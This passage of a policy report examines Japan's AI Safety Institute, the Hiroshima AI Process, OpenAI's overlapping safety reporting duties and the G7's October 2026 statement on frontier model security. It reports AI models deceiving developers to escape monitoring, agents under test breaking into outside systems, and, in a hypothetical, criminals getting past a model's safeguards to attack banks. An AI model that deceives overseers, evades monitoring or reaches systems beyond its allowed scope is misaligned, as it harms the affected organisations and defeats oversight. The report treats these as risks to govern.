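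The Cabinet Office found that Japan's AI Safety Institute lacked the resources to build its own testing tools or evaluate models, did not look for hidden backdoors, and as a result only produced guides for companies. The institute did release a free evaluation tool in September 2025, described in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), but the Cabinet Office credits the work to contractors such as NEC. The National Institute of Informatics also prepared Japanese safety data that the AI Safety Institute passed to other countries under its own name. This use of other organizations' work helps explain how such a small institute could co-lead the Network's joint tests.

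The Cabinet Office had a reason to stress the weaknesses, since it was arguing for a bigger institute and considering whether to help supervise it. The government has already provided ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute. In December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for a staff of 200, like the UK's, but under the roadmap the staff would reach only 60 in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028.

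Under the plan, the institute would start testing frontier models for misuse, including help with chemical and biological weapons. It would begin with developers that have signed cooperation agreements, as Anthropic did in October 2025. Anthropic's agreement covers shared evaluation methods and benchmarks, but the Cabinet Office's summary does not mention access to unreleased models. The Cabinet Office also asked other ministries to lend about 13 officials, only one of whom would handle relations with foreign institutes.

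### The crosswalk with the United States

The communications and economy ministries combined their work in the AI Guidelines for Business, voluntary guidance they published in April 2024. The institute helps the economy ministry run the study group that updates the guidelines. Japan and the US also produced a crosswalk, which matches the guidelines to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American guide to managing AI risks. They began this work in January 2024, a month before the institute existed, and published a table of terms that April and a table of concepts in September.

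The second table, NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, starts from 39 topics in the American framework's handbook. Japan identified the passages in its guidelines that dealt with each topic, and the table compares the two texts. By a count of its entries, the table notes no differences for 33 of the 39 topics, which NIST explains as meaning no major difference in concept. The examples below come from that table and from NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, which covers the terms.

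| Item | US framework | Japanese guidelines | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The system keeps up its performance in varied circumstances | The same, and it avoids badly wrong decisions about unrelated events | Close |
| Security | Protect confidentiality, integrity and availability | The same, using measures that are reasonable for current technology | Close |
| Attacks on AI systems | Treat them as a risk and test for them by red-teaming | Treat them as a risk | Partial |
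| Retiring a system | Assign responsibility for shutting it down safely | Give stakeholders the necessary information after the service ends | Same topic, different duties |
| Privacy | Defined | Not defined | None in the terms |

A company could follow the Japanese advice on retiring a system by notifying its customers, without planning a safe shutdown. The table of terms shows that the Japanese guidelines don't define privacy, yet the table of concepts notes no differences on it. Both tables can be right, because guidelines can call for privacy protection without defining privacy. But a company that read only the table of concepts might think the two texts were closer than they are.

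Because the second table starts from the 39 American topics, it can't show what Japan covers and the US leaves out. The first table shows some of this by listing Japanese terms that the American framework does not define, such as "human-centric" and "ensuring fair competition".

The institute itself is the main known user of the crosswalk, and says it drew on the work for its guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming. The evaluation guide came out on the same day as the second table and the red-teaming guide a week later, so the institute was probably working on all three together. The red-teaming guide also addressed a subject on which the American framework had more material. There is no public record of a company or another government using the crosswalk.

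The institute also presents it as a link to other frameworks, because the US has made similar tables for international standards and Singapore's AI Verify. But each comparison can miss differences, so a third framework that matches the American text on retiring a system may not match the Japanese one.

### Do the evaluation guides use the code of conduct?

The institute's evaluation guide appears to draw on the Hiroshima commitments indirectly, because it is based on the business guidelines, which seem to incorporate them. The second crosswalk refers to passages of the guidelines numbered up to XI, and their subjects largely follow the order of the Hiroshima code's eleven actions. Passage II appears under monitoring after release, III under limitations, IV under incidents and V under governance.

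However, the institute's account of how it developed the guides cites the business guidelines and the crosswalk but not the code. Its report for 2024 covers its international work at some length without mentioning the Hiroshima process. A Japanese company that follows the red-teaming guide is probably doing much of what action 1 of the code recommends, but it has to work out for itself which OECD questions this helps to answer. A short table matching the guides to those questions would be an easy improvement, as the institute has made similar tables before.

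Japan's 2025 AI law may bring the Hiroshima process and the country's AI safety institute closer together. The law provides for national guidelines in line with the process, and the Cabinet Office wants the institute to give technical support to government investigations under the law.

### What the Friends have agreed to do

Countries that join the Friends Group commit only to supporting the spirit of the process. The group had 69 countries and the EU as members in August 2026, and the Partners' Community had 52 companies and organisations in October, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

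The group adopted its Action Plan 2026 in Tokyo on 16 March. The plan covers about a year, is voluntary throughout, and lists activities under AI governance and the practical use of AI. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) gives the leaders of each activity, including:

- workshops on the OECD's AI principles and reporting framework, led by the OECD, Japan's communications ministry and Thailand's foreign ministry
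- seminars on AI governance, led by government bodies in Japan, Egypt and Singapore together with companies and other organisations
- comparisons of the Hiroshima texts with other frameworks, including one in which Japan and Singapore match the code to guidance from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries
- AI courses in Japan for Friends Group members, led by the World Bank and the communications ministry

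Only four of the group's 66 members at the time (Japan, Egypt, Singapore and Thailand) lead an activity through a ministry or regulator. Several company entries mainly describe existing work, such as the over 40 transparency cards Autodesk has already published. The plan does not require governments to write the code into law or to ask their companies to report.

The plan does not mention a safety institute either. The closest item to the institutes' work is a workshop by SaferAI, a European non-profit, on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI. The comparison with the ASEAN guidance is essentially another crosswalk, but the plan lists no role in it for the Japanese institute. This is a missed opportunity that the Japanese government could correct without a treaty or G7 decision.

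### Countries the Network does not reach

The Friends Group reaches much further than the Network. At least 34 of its 69 countries have no seat in the Network, either of their own or through the EU. The Network has nine member countries, and the EU's seat covers 26 states besides France, so at most 35 of the Friends can be represented there. Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt, which joined the Friends Group in 2025, are among those without a seat.

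Attendance has fallen as membership has grown. About 40 countries and regions came to the first meeting in February 2025, when the group had about 55 members, according to *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In March 2026, only 34 of 66 members came, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). Nine countries sent ministers, including Cambodia, Laos and Peru, so some governments outside the Network take the group seriously.

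These countries gain contacts and training from the group, but they do not take part in testing models. The institute does some outreach of its own, and by early 2025 it had lectured on courses run by JICA, Japan's development agency, for officials from countries such as Uganda, Zambia and Tonga. The Cabinet Office now wants it to help widen the Network by offering technical support to emerging countries in Southeast Asia, Central Asia and elsewhere. JICA also runs AI training under the Friends Group's plan, so it would be a natural place to combine the two efforts. Otherwise the same officials in Jakarta or Cairo may get separate invitations from Japan to training on reporting and on testing.

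### More members, but few extra reports

Wider membership has not obviously led to more reporting. From February 2025, the Friends Group grew from about 55 members to 70 by August 2026, and the Partners' Community grew from 16 to 52 by October 2026. Over roughly the same period, the number of organisations reporting rose only from 25 to 31. Without the nine French reports, it would have fallen to 22, although some reports from other countries were not yet due.

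A weak link between the two numbers is unsurprising, because many of the newer Friends have few companies that develop advanced AI, and companies from some member countries could not file in the first year. The workshops may lead to reports later.

Seven Japanese organisations filed reports in the first batch and seven in the second round, though many more could report. CAIDP lists the first seven as NEC, NTT, Fujitsu, KDDI, SoftBank, Rakuten and Preferred Networks. The second seven included Hitachi but not SoftBank or Preferred Networks. Japan could probably get more reports by pressing its own companies, as France did, than by recruiting more governments.

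## What one developer has to report, and to whom

When a government presses its companies to file Hiroshima reports, as France did in 2026, it adds to what they already report elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, filed with the OECD in both rounds and signed the safety commitments that governments collected at the 2024 Seoul summit. It has also written a single document to cover its duties under both the EU Code of Practice and California's law on frontier models.

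### Two promises and two legal regimes

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to the British and South Korean governments on 21 May 2024. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them. According to the UK government, the companies promised accountable governance, openness about their approach to safety, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that all 16 also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit. The UK government last updated its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in February 2025, when it added more companies.

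California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to developers whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

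The EU Code of Practice, which includes a safety and security chapter, is voluntary, but developers adopt it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (hereafter "its governance framework") treats both the chapter and the Californian law as baseline legal requirements.

| Framework | Status | Does it bind OpenAI? | Who receives the answers | Who checks them |
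|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD reporting framework | Version 2.0, open for reports at any time | No | The public, through the OECD | OECD staff check completeness but not substance |
| Seoul commitments | Made in May 2024, with signatories added by February 2025 | No | The public | No official body on public record |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | In use by OpenAI through its Irish company | The code is voluntary, but the Act behind it is binding | The EU AI Office, with a summary for the public | The EU AI Office, which enforces the Act |
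| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | The public, and state officials for sensitive matters | State officials review incident reports, and the attorney general can seek penalties |

The OECD (2026) calls its own questionnaire "the only international framework" for reporting on trustworthy AI. That description is fair only if the safety frameworks that companies publish under the Seoul commitments don't count as reports.

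### Six items in four frameworks

The next table compares what OpenAI is asked to do under each framework. The OECD column is based on the first version of the OECD's questionnaire, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, which OpenAI answered in 2025. The EU column is based on OpenAI's own account of its duties, which a company has some reason to describe narrowly. The recipients and checks are the same as in the table above unless a cell lists others.

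| Item | OECD (voluntary) | Seoul (voluntary) | EU chapter (voluntary code, binding Act) | SB 53 (binding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-risk evaluation | Describe how it defines, finds and evaluates risks | Hold back a model if it can't sufficiently reduce the risks | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and record this in a report on each model | Set thresholds, assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary for each new model |
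| Outside testing | Explain whether and how it uses independent experts | Encourage outsiders to find and report problems | Seek outside input, which OpenAI says it "may" do | Describe its use of third parties and disclose their part in each assessment |
| Security of model weights | Describe how it limits access to unreleased weights | Protect unreleased weights | Give its models adequate protection against attack | Describe how it protects unreleased weights against outsiders and insiders |
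| Serious incidents | Describe how it records incidents and shares information | No separate item | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| Governance | Describe how risk management fits into its governance | Have accountable governance structures | Have a board oversee systemic risk | Describe the practices that make sure it follows its own framework |
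| Published policy | Say whether it publishes its risk policies | Publish a safety framework | Publish a summary of its safety framework | Publish a framework, review it every year and explain major changes |

Five of the six items appear in all four columns, and serious incidents appear in three, so OpenAI has to deal with every item more than once. This count is based on this report's interpretation of the texts. If an item counted as repeated only where one paragraph could satisfy every reader, the count would fall to about three (weights, governance and published policy).

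The frameworks differ more on outside testing than the table shows. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* lists independent assessments among the things a Californian framework must include, but the law only requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties and to disclose, for each new model, how far they were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that no third party was involved.

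Reporting requirements differ most on incidents. The OECD asks for a general account of how a company deals with them, and OpenAI answered in 2025 that it shares information "when appropriate". California requires a report on each critical incident, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it defines the term narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is hurt as a result. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The accidental break-ins during company tests that complicated the German institute's division of labour would probably not qualify, because nobody was hurt.

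### Two descriptions of the same security

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The OECD and California therefore ask OpenAI to explain how it protects its weights, while the Seoul commitments and the EU chapter call for it to protect them.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that only staff whose roles require it have access to unreleased weights. It also lists cryptographic protection, physical security at data centres, real-time monitoring, annual independent audits and a team that looks for insider threats. The company's governance framework has more specific controls. Weights are encrypted in storage and in transit, several people have to approve access, and staff who use an unreleased model through an interface face rate limits. Models run in isolated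 environments with restricted outgoing connections.

The two passages contain much of the same information but share no full sentence, so someone had to write each one separately. OpenAI did not have to change its security to answer the second time. It only had to repeat a few hundred words of drafting and the review by lawyers and security staff, which may well have taken more work than the drafting.

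OpenAI filed its OECD report in April 2025, five months before California's SB 53 became law. It could have reused the report's language in the text it later wrote for California, but evidently chose not to. The OECD had asked about information security in general, with model weights as one part, so OpenAI would have had to edit its earlier answer anyway.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers questions on risk by referring readers to a page on the company's website about its voluntary commitments. OpenAI's report is 30 pages long, three times the length of Anthropic's, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues. About a third of the first 24 reports relied heavily on outside links. Bogen and colleagues advise companies to paste the linked text into their answers instead.

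Some of the repetition came from the OECD's own form. In the first five of its seven sections, at least six of OpenAI's answers referred wholly or partly to another answer. For example, when asked about independent experts, the company referred back to its answer on red-teaming. About a third of the organisations did the same. The OECD could fix this by itself, and has at least tried to in version 2.0.

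### One document for two laws

OpenAI wrote its 20-page governance framework to avoid duplicate reporting in California and the EU. The document serves as both the framework that California's SB 53 requires the company to publish and the public summary of OpenAI's safety and security framework for the EU.

The company also documents its risk assessments in a form that serves both the EU and California. The Safety and Security Model Report it prepares for the EU is what Californian law calls a transparency report. California makes this easier by accepting the required information as part of a larger document, such as a system card. This is the clearest formal recognition of existing paperwork in any of the four frameworks, but system cards were already common in the industry, and recognising them is different from accepting a report made to another government. As of mid-October 2026, there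 is no public record of the OECD, the EU or California accepting a report filed under one of the other three frameworks in place of its own.

Combining the two sets of duties can blur their differences. In SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's definition gives "greater than 50 fatalities" as an example and does not mention injuries. An incident that seriously injured 60 people would therefore meet the legal test but not OpenAI's example. The company's broader phrase "severe harm" may well cover it, but the definition does not make this clear.

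The EU's reader may also find the document incomplete. It covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which is not among the catastrophic risks in the Californian law. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring a model after release works better for this risk than testing it beforehand.

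OpenAI's documents are also hard to compare over time. In its 2025 report to the OECD, the company rated dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical", the levels in its Preparedness Framework. The governance framework uses the three tiers and does not explain how they relate to the older levels.

Two parts of OpenAI are responsible for the same document. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance in the EU. Major changes to the document go to the Irish company's board and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

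The deadlines also remain separate:

- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, OpenAI sends California a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models.
- Every six months, it decides whether to update the EU report on its most capable models.
- Every year, it reports to the OECD and reviews its published framework.
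- With each new frontier model, it publishes a report on that model.

The first three come to eight scheduled tasks a year, not counting any work triggered by a model release or an incident. This is a modest amount of work for a company of OpenAI's size, though several of the tasks probably involve the same specialists.

### Evidence on the cost

As of mid-October 2026, no official body has published an estimate of what the four frameworks together cost one developer. Most of the evidence is general argument, usually from people with a stake in the answer.

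After the OECD's 2024 pilot, the G7 wanted to prevent duplication with other reporting frameworks, but the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) gives no figures for the hours or costs of reporting. The pilot's participants included global technology companies, which would save time with a shorter form, and AI compliance and auditing firms, which can earn money by helping others complete a long one.

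*Shaping Global AI Governance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that compatible rules within the G7 are crucial to avoid "duplicate compliance costs", because most of the companies developing advanced AI are based in G7 countries. This is plausible, but it is a prediction made before any company had filed a Hiroshima report.

The best independent evidence is indirect. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the reporting framework later filed a report. The others may have thought the work too expensive or seen little benefit in it. Confusion is a less likely reason, because they knew the questions well. Some stakeholders told the researchers that the open-ended questions took time to answer because companies had to decide what to include and how to present it. This is a greater burden for a small firm than for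 OpenAI.

The bodies that run the frameworks tend to emphasise the benefits. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications leads the country's work on the Hiroshima process, and its *Reporting Framework* highlights the internal benefits that participants reported. In SB 53, the California Legislature declared that voluntary reporting by developers was not always consistent or sufficient, and that the public needed mandatory and standardised reports. A legislature passing a reporting law would be expected to find this, and its own analysis names three outside groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the bill's source. Still, the finding agrees with what Bogen and colleagues later found in the Hiroshima reports, and the Legislature limited the burden by sparing smaller companies the heavier duties.

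In its governance framework, OpenAI does not complain about the reporting burden. It acknowledges that the framework overlaps in some areas with its Preparedness Framework, but it keeps both because it wants a policy that can go beyond the law and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. At least some of the overlap in its paperwork is therefore its own choice, and probably a good one.

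### Different readers

Companies complain that they have to answer the same question several times. The usual reply, that different readers need different details, is clearly right for some items. An emergency official needs to hear about a dangerous incident within hours or days, and the developer will be more candid if the report stays private. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The OECD publishes its reports in full once a year, which is too slow and too public for reporting incidents. The EU AI Office needs enough evidence to judge whether a developer has kept a model's risks acceptable, while a business customer may want only two pages.

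The reply is much weaker for descriptions of company-wide practice, such as OpenAI's two passages on weights. Both are public and could have the same readers, and one complete account would serve those readers better. Bogen and colleagues suggest layered reports, with a plain summary for most readers and technical annexes for experts. A developer could then write each part once and direct each reader to the right layer.

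The OECD could start with the text that developers already publish under SB 53. The OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires companies to answer every question truthfully, but it doesn't require new wording. OpenAI could paste the description of its security controls into its next report and write new answers only on subjects that SB 53 leaves out, such as watermarks and work on global problems. The OECD (2026) says it is aligning the questionnaire with several risk management systems to promote interoperability. An easy way to do that would be to tell developers which passages from other documents it will accept.

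Overlap also has a benefit, because a false claim in a voluntary report to the OECD could break Californian law. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds. As written, this prohibition is not limited to the documents that the law requires. The OECD can only remove a dishonest company from its list, whereas the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty. CSIS had suggested something similar, that the Hiroshima code might influence contracts and court decisions on liability. There is no public record so far of the attorney general using the law in this way.

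### Where the safety institutes come in

In its 2025 report to the OECD, OpenAI named the British and American institutes among the outside bodies that helped check its models, along with METR and Apollo, two independent evaluators. It also mentioned the voluntary testing agreements it signed with both institutes in August 2024. OpenAI does not name any institute in its governance framework, which has legal consequences. It says there that it "may" seek input from outside evaluators, and that it uses feedback from the US government, the European Commission and other agencies where appropriate.

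SB 53 makes institutes' work slightly easier. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can send an unreleased model to an institute without first publishing a report. When the developer releases the model, it must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessment, but the law does not clearly require it to publish what an institute found in its own tests. OpenAI's report to the OECD illustrates the difference. Its examples of outside findings in the company's system cards include tests of o1 by Apollo and METR, but not those by the two government institutes.

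Incident reports mostly bypass the institutes. The Californian authorities may pass them to the state's legislature and governor, state agencies and the federal government. The US centre, a federal body, could receive them if someone in the federal government forwarded them. The law provides no similar route to the UK institute, which could test a new model without knowing that an earlier version had caused a reportable incident.

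The EU AI Office is the exception because it both enforces the rules for developers and belongs to the Network. It could find a weak point in a developer's risk assessment and choose its next test accordingly. Confidentiality would probably limit what it could tell the other members about why it chose that test.

Institutes without access to reports or unreleased models can still influence developers through their guidance. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they build national and international standards and industry best practice into their frameworks. OpenAI cites NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as an influence. If OpenAI also drew on the Network's 2026 testing guidance, institutes in Nairobi or Seoul would have some influence on how it tests models that they may never see before release.

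## The G7's October 2026 statement on frontier model security

California's law gives state officials a way to learn of a dangerous AI incident, but it provides no route for warning a foreign government's institute. On 20 October 2026, G7 digital and technology ministers met online to discuss how their governments could share information about such incidents. France, which holds the 2026 G7 presidency, published a chair's statement afterwards. The statement lists the Network and the OECD reporting framework as useful existing work but gives neither a task.

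### From Paris to the October meeting

The same ministers had met in Paris on 29 May. Much of that meeting was about children's safety online, according to the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*, but the ministers also adopted several paragraphs on AI. They praised the revised reporting framework and promised to start talks on "improving mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". The declaration (G7, 2026) provides for the OECD and members of the Network to take part.

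This plan was sensible because it would combine the developers' accounts with the institutes' testing expertise. But the ministers set no date for a result and did not decide who would write it up. As of early November 2026, there is no public record of the talks producing a comparison.

The Straits Times reports that G7 leaders meeting at Evian in June planned to have finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. Economists and supervisors can do most of this without seeing an unreleased model. The leaders also discussed the "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models. By mid-June, digital ministers, finance officials and cybersecurity experts all had some responsibility for the same few models.

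The October meeting also followed accidents that summer in which AI agents under test reached outside systems. Crime was another concern, and Jiji Press reports that AI misuse has been cited as a factor in a sharp increase in unauthorised access to Japanese companies' computer systems.

### What changed between May and October

The October statement goes further than the May declaration on most points. The table's right-hand column follows 春夏冬's description of the Japanese communications ministry's provisional translation.

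| Subject | Declaration of 29 May | Chair's statement of 20 October |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in the models | Design flaws and cybersecurity weaknesses | Cybersecurity problems, and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control |
| Misuse | Cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and radiological capabilities | The same |
| What developers should do | Encourages "responsible approaches" in general terms | Ministers discussed measures at every stage, including before release |
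| Risk assessment | Talks on making frameworks comparable | Recommends using existing work, including the Network's and the OECD's |
| Incidents | Not covered | G7 members need a coordinated approach to sharing information |
| New G7 body | None | A high-level group, as an option |

The reference to loss of control is the most striking addition. In May the ministers had treated AI much like any other software with security flaws. The October text also covers models that do things their developers did not intend, as happened over the summer.

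The institutes may welcome that the statement addresses measures before release, but France described all cooperation with developers as voluntary, so an institute that had lost early access to a model could not use the statement to demand that access back.

France listed four kinds of existing work that governments could draw on:

- the Network's work on measuring and evaluating advanced AI
- technical standards, particularly from ISO/IEC, which works internationally, and from the European bodies ETSI and CEN-CENELEC
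- the OECD's working party on AI governance
- the Hiroshima reporting framework

The ministers listed bodies but did not describe the work each should do, set dates or specify who would receive the results. The list therefore assigns no tasks, and it would still be accurate if every body on it carried on as before.

The bodies on the list are also poorly suited to sharing news of incidents quickly. Standards bodies work by consensus over long periods, companies report to the OECD only once a year, and the Network's founding text doesn't give it the job of issuing alerts. These bodies could help governments agree in advance on what counts as a serious incident and how to describe one, but governments would still need another way to warn each other when one occurs.

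The G7 also does not control the Network, four of whose ten members are outside the G7. Two of those four, Kenya and South Korea, took part in the October meeting, but France had invited them only for the item on protecting young people online. So they were not part of the discussion of how the G7 might use work their institutes help produce.

### A statement by the chair alone

All G7 members negotiate the wording of a ministerial declaration. Japan's communications ministry says the May text was "adopted as the outcome document" in its *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). A declaration is not legally binding, but other governments can hold a member to the wording it accepted.

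A chair's statement is the chair's own account of a meeting, and the other members don't have to approve it. The form is common in the G7. For example, *Chairs' statement on G7 Cybersecurity Working Group meeting* (Khoury and MacSween, 2025) is a summary of that group's plans signed by its two Canadian co-chairs.

The October wording reflects this status. The sentence about the global nature of frontier AI's risks and opportunities expresses only the French presidency's view. The ministers "discussed" what developers could do, without committing anyone to require it. The high-level group is one of several measures members were able to consider.

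Some press coverage missed the difference. Jiji Press reported that the G7 had "agreed" to strengthen cooperation on AI safety and that ministers had agreed to consider common methods for assessing risks. They may have agreed to this in conversation, but France's statement is not evidence that they did. Agreeing to consider common methods also would not commit them to adopting any.

France had wanted a joint statement, but the US would not join one and asked the other six countries to wait for the results of its own assessment. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the French Senate that she had held two ministerial meetings, in September and October, to win support for a high-level group. This account comes from UA.News' *США не підтримали ініціативу Франції щодо безпеки передового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Politico Europe report. Jiji Press describes the October meeting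 as the ministers' first since May, so the September one may have been informal.

An anonymous White House official largely corroborated the minister's account to Politico, which matters because a minister whose plan has failed has some reason to blame another government. The official called the French proposal a vaguely defined structure and said the administration was worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. The two governments apparently agree on who stopped the plan, though they disagree about whether it was a good one.

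The statement's content is probably stronger because its status is weaker. France wrote it without American approval, so it could include incident-sharing and a new group, which a joint text might have had to leave out. However, no other government has formally accepted those passages.

### The four existing channels

In a footnote, France listed four G7 channels that governments could already use to coordinate. The channels belong to different tracks, or parts of the G7's work, which different ministries usually run.

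The digital and technology working group belongs to the track that produced the May declaration and deals with the Hiroshima process, so the track's officials are the most likely to know the OECD reports and the AI developers. The footnote does not describe the group's membership.

The Cybersecurity Working Group brings together national cybersecurity agencies. *G7* (2026), from the French agency ANSSI, describes a meeting ANSSI hosted in Paris on 27 May, two days before the ministers met there. The four priorities were AI, small businesses, telecoms and the move to encryption that quantum computers can't break.

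The group has also agreed on the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" for AI, which is roughly a list of an AI system's ingredients. If someone discovers a flaw in one component, a company with such a list can quickly check whether it uses that component. According to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), Germany and Italy negotiated the document that sets out these contents. They are the only two G7 countries without their own seats in the Network, so the cybersecurity group gives them a technical role in AI security that they lack among the institutes.

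The G7 Cyber Expert Group (CEG) consists of cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities. In October 2025 it encouraged governments to monitor AI, work with companies and universities, and deal with new cyber risks early (G7 CEG, 2025). The advice is reasonable, but it doesn't tell a central bank what to do during an attack.

The Ise-Shima Cyber Group, named after the site of Japan's 2016 G7 summit, is part of the foreign affairs track under the French presidency. It would be most obviously useful if one government suspected another of an attack.

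These channels already have some contact. In the May declaration, ministers acknowledged that the Cybersecurity Working Group's results had informed their own discussions on AI. That kind of exchange works when officials have months to read each other's papers, but an attack could leave them only hours.

### An attack on banks in two countries

A fictional incident shows how the channels might work together. Criminals get past the safeguards of an American frontier model and use it to find a flaw in widely used payment software. They break into an Italian bank on Monday and a Canadian bank on Tuesday. On Wednesday the model's developer notices the criminals' accounts and closes them.

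The footnote lists no emergency duties for any of the channels, so the roles in this table are inferred from each channel's membership.

| Channel | What it could do | What it would probably lack |
|---|---|---|
| Digital and technology working group | Ask the developer how the criminals got past its safeguards | Any power to make the developer answer |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | Share technical traces of the attack and warn other users of the software | Details of how the criminals used the model |
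| Cyber Expert Group | Find out which other banks are exposed and whether payments can continue | Knowledge of the model and its safeguards |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Coordinate a diplomatic response if a foreign government was involved | A clear role if the attackers are ordinary criminals |

The cybersecurity agencies and the financial authorities would both act, and both would need to know how the intruders got in, which software they attacked and what they took. The banks' security staff might have to answer these questions twice while still trying to remove the intruders.

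The two inquiries would duplicate some work, but the agencies would use the answers differently. A cybersecurity agency has to warn hospitals and shops that use the same payment software, while a central bank has to decide whether the banks can keep paying each other. Each authority must decide for itself what to do next, but both could work from one account of the break-in. A common incident form that the banks filled in once would remove most of the extra work.

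None of the four channels would be responsible for testing the model. Closing the criminals' accounts wouldn't fix the weakness they used, so someone would have to check whether the same trick still worked on that model and whether it worked on other developers' models. This is work for a safety institute, but France listed the Network as a source of existing work, not as one of the channels. The US centre or the UK institute might do the tests if the developer cooperated. Italy, where the first attack took place, has no comparable institute.

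The developer would know things nobody else did, such as what the criminals typed and what the model answered. It might not have to tell any government quickly, since even California's law would probably not count a theft from two banks as a critical incident unless the losses were enormous. Asking the developer to share the information voluntarily could work, particularly if it wanted to show it was behaving responsibly. The digital working group would make the request, and it would work better if the group had agreed with developers beforehand on whom to call.

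Countries outside the G7 might also get the warning late. A bank in Singapore could be running the same payment software, but Singapore belongs to none of the four channels. The warning would probably still reach it, because cybersecurity agencies and central banks have many contacts of their own. Those contacts would probably make the response inside the G7 faster than the table suggests, since an Italian official who needs help from Ottawa can call a counterpart there without waiting for a working group.

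The case would be harder if no criminals were involved, for example if an AI agent broke into the Italian bank by accident while a developer or an institute was testing the agent. The bank would still report a cyberattack, and the cybersecurity agencies would look for an attacker. The organisation running the test might be the only one that could explain what had happened, and it would have to admit its own mistake to do so. According to Jiji Press, the ministers discussed rapid reporting of cyberattacks involving advanced AI. Unless governments define that phrase broadly, a tester could argue that an accident was not an attack and did not need to be reported.

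### What a high-level group could add

The high-level group in France's statement would help the four channels work together, including when a serious problem with a frontier model developed quickly and affected several policy areas. In the bank case, it could decide which channel should lead, make sure the banks got one set of questions, and bring in an institute to test the model. This would deal with the most obvious weaknesses in the current arrangement.

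The four channels may not need a fifth body to connect them, though. On the first day of an attack, an up-to-date contact list and an agreed lead channel for each type of incident would probably help more than a meeting of senior officials, who are busy and know little about payment software. The high-level group would be more useful for decisions that specialists can't make alone, such as whether to name a developer publicly or press it to withdraw a model.

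Much of the coordination would also have to happen inside each country, because a G7 group can't pass on a warning that one ministry has failed to send to another. 春夏冬 points out that Japan would need an arrangement between its ministries to take part effectively, since the four channels cut across digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs. This could be difficult, as the Japanese government's own AI consultations produced a complaint that it had no forum for settling its international position.

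The group that Le Hénanff described to the Senate was more ambitious than the one in the statement, because it would have tested frontier models as well as sharing information about risks and incidents. The G7 members with institutes already discuss testing in the Network, so a second testing group would have drawn on many of the same specialists. It would have given Germany and Italy seats of their own but left out Singapore, which has organised much of the Network's joint testing. It would also have needed the same permission from American developers, and perhaps from the White House, that the UK institute failed to get in September.

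The American complaint about bureaucracy is therefore fair for the testing role but much weaker for the coordinating role, which nobody currently performs. France could make its proposal harder to refuse by dropping the tests and asking only for a common incident form, a list of contacts and a rule about who leads. The institutes could then do any testing that an incident required.

The US may still see little advantage in a duty to share information. If its own authorities test new models first, as Politico reported in September, it can expect to learn about many problems before its partners do, so it would mostly give information rather than receive it. It would gain when an attack began abroad, as in the bank example, because American banks use foreign software too and an early warning from Rome could help them a good deal.

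### After the October meeting

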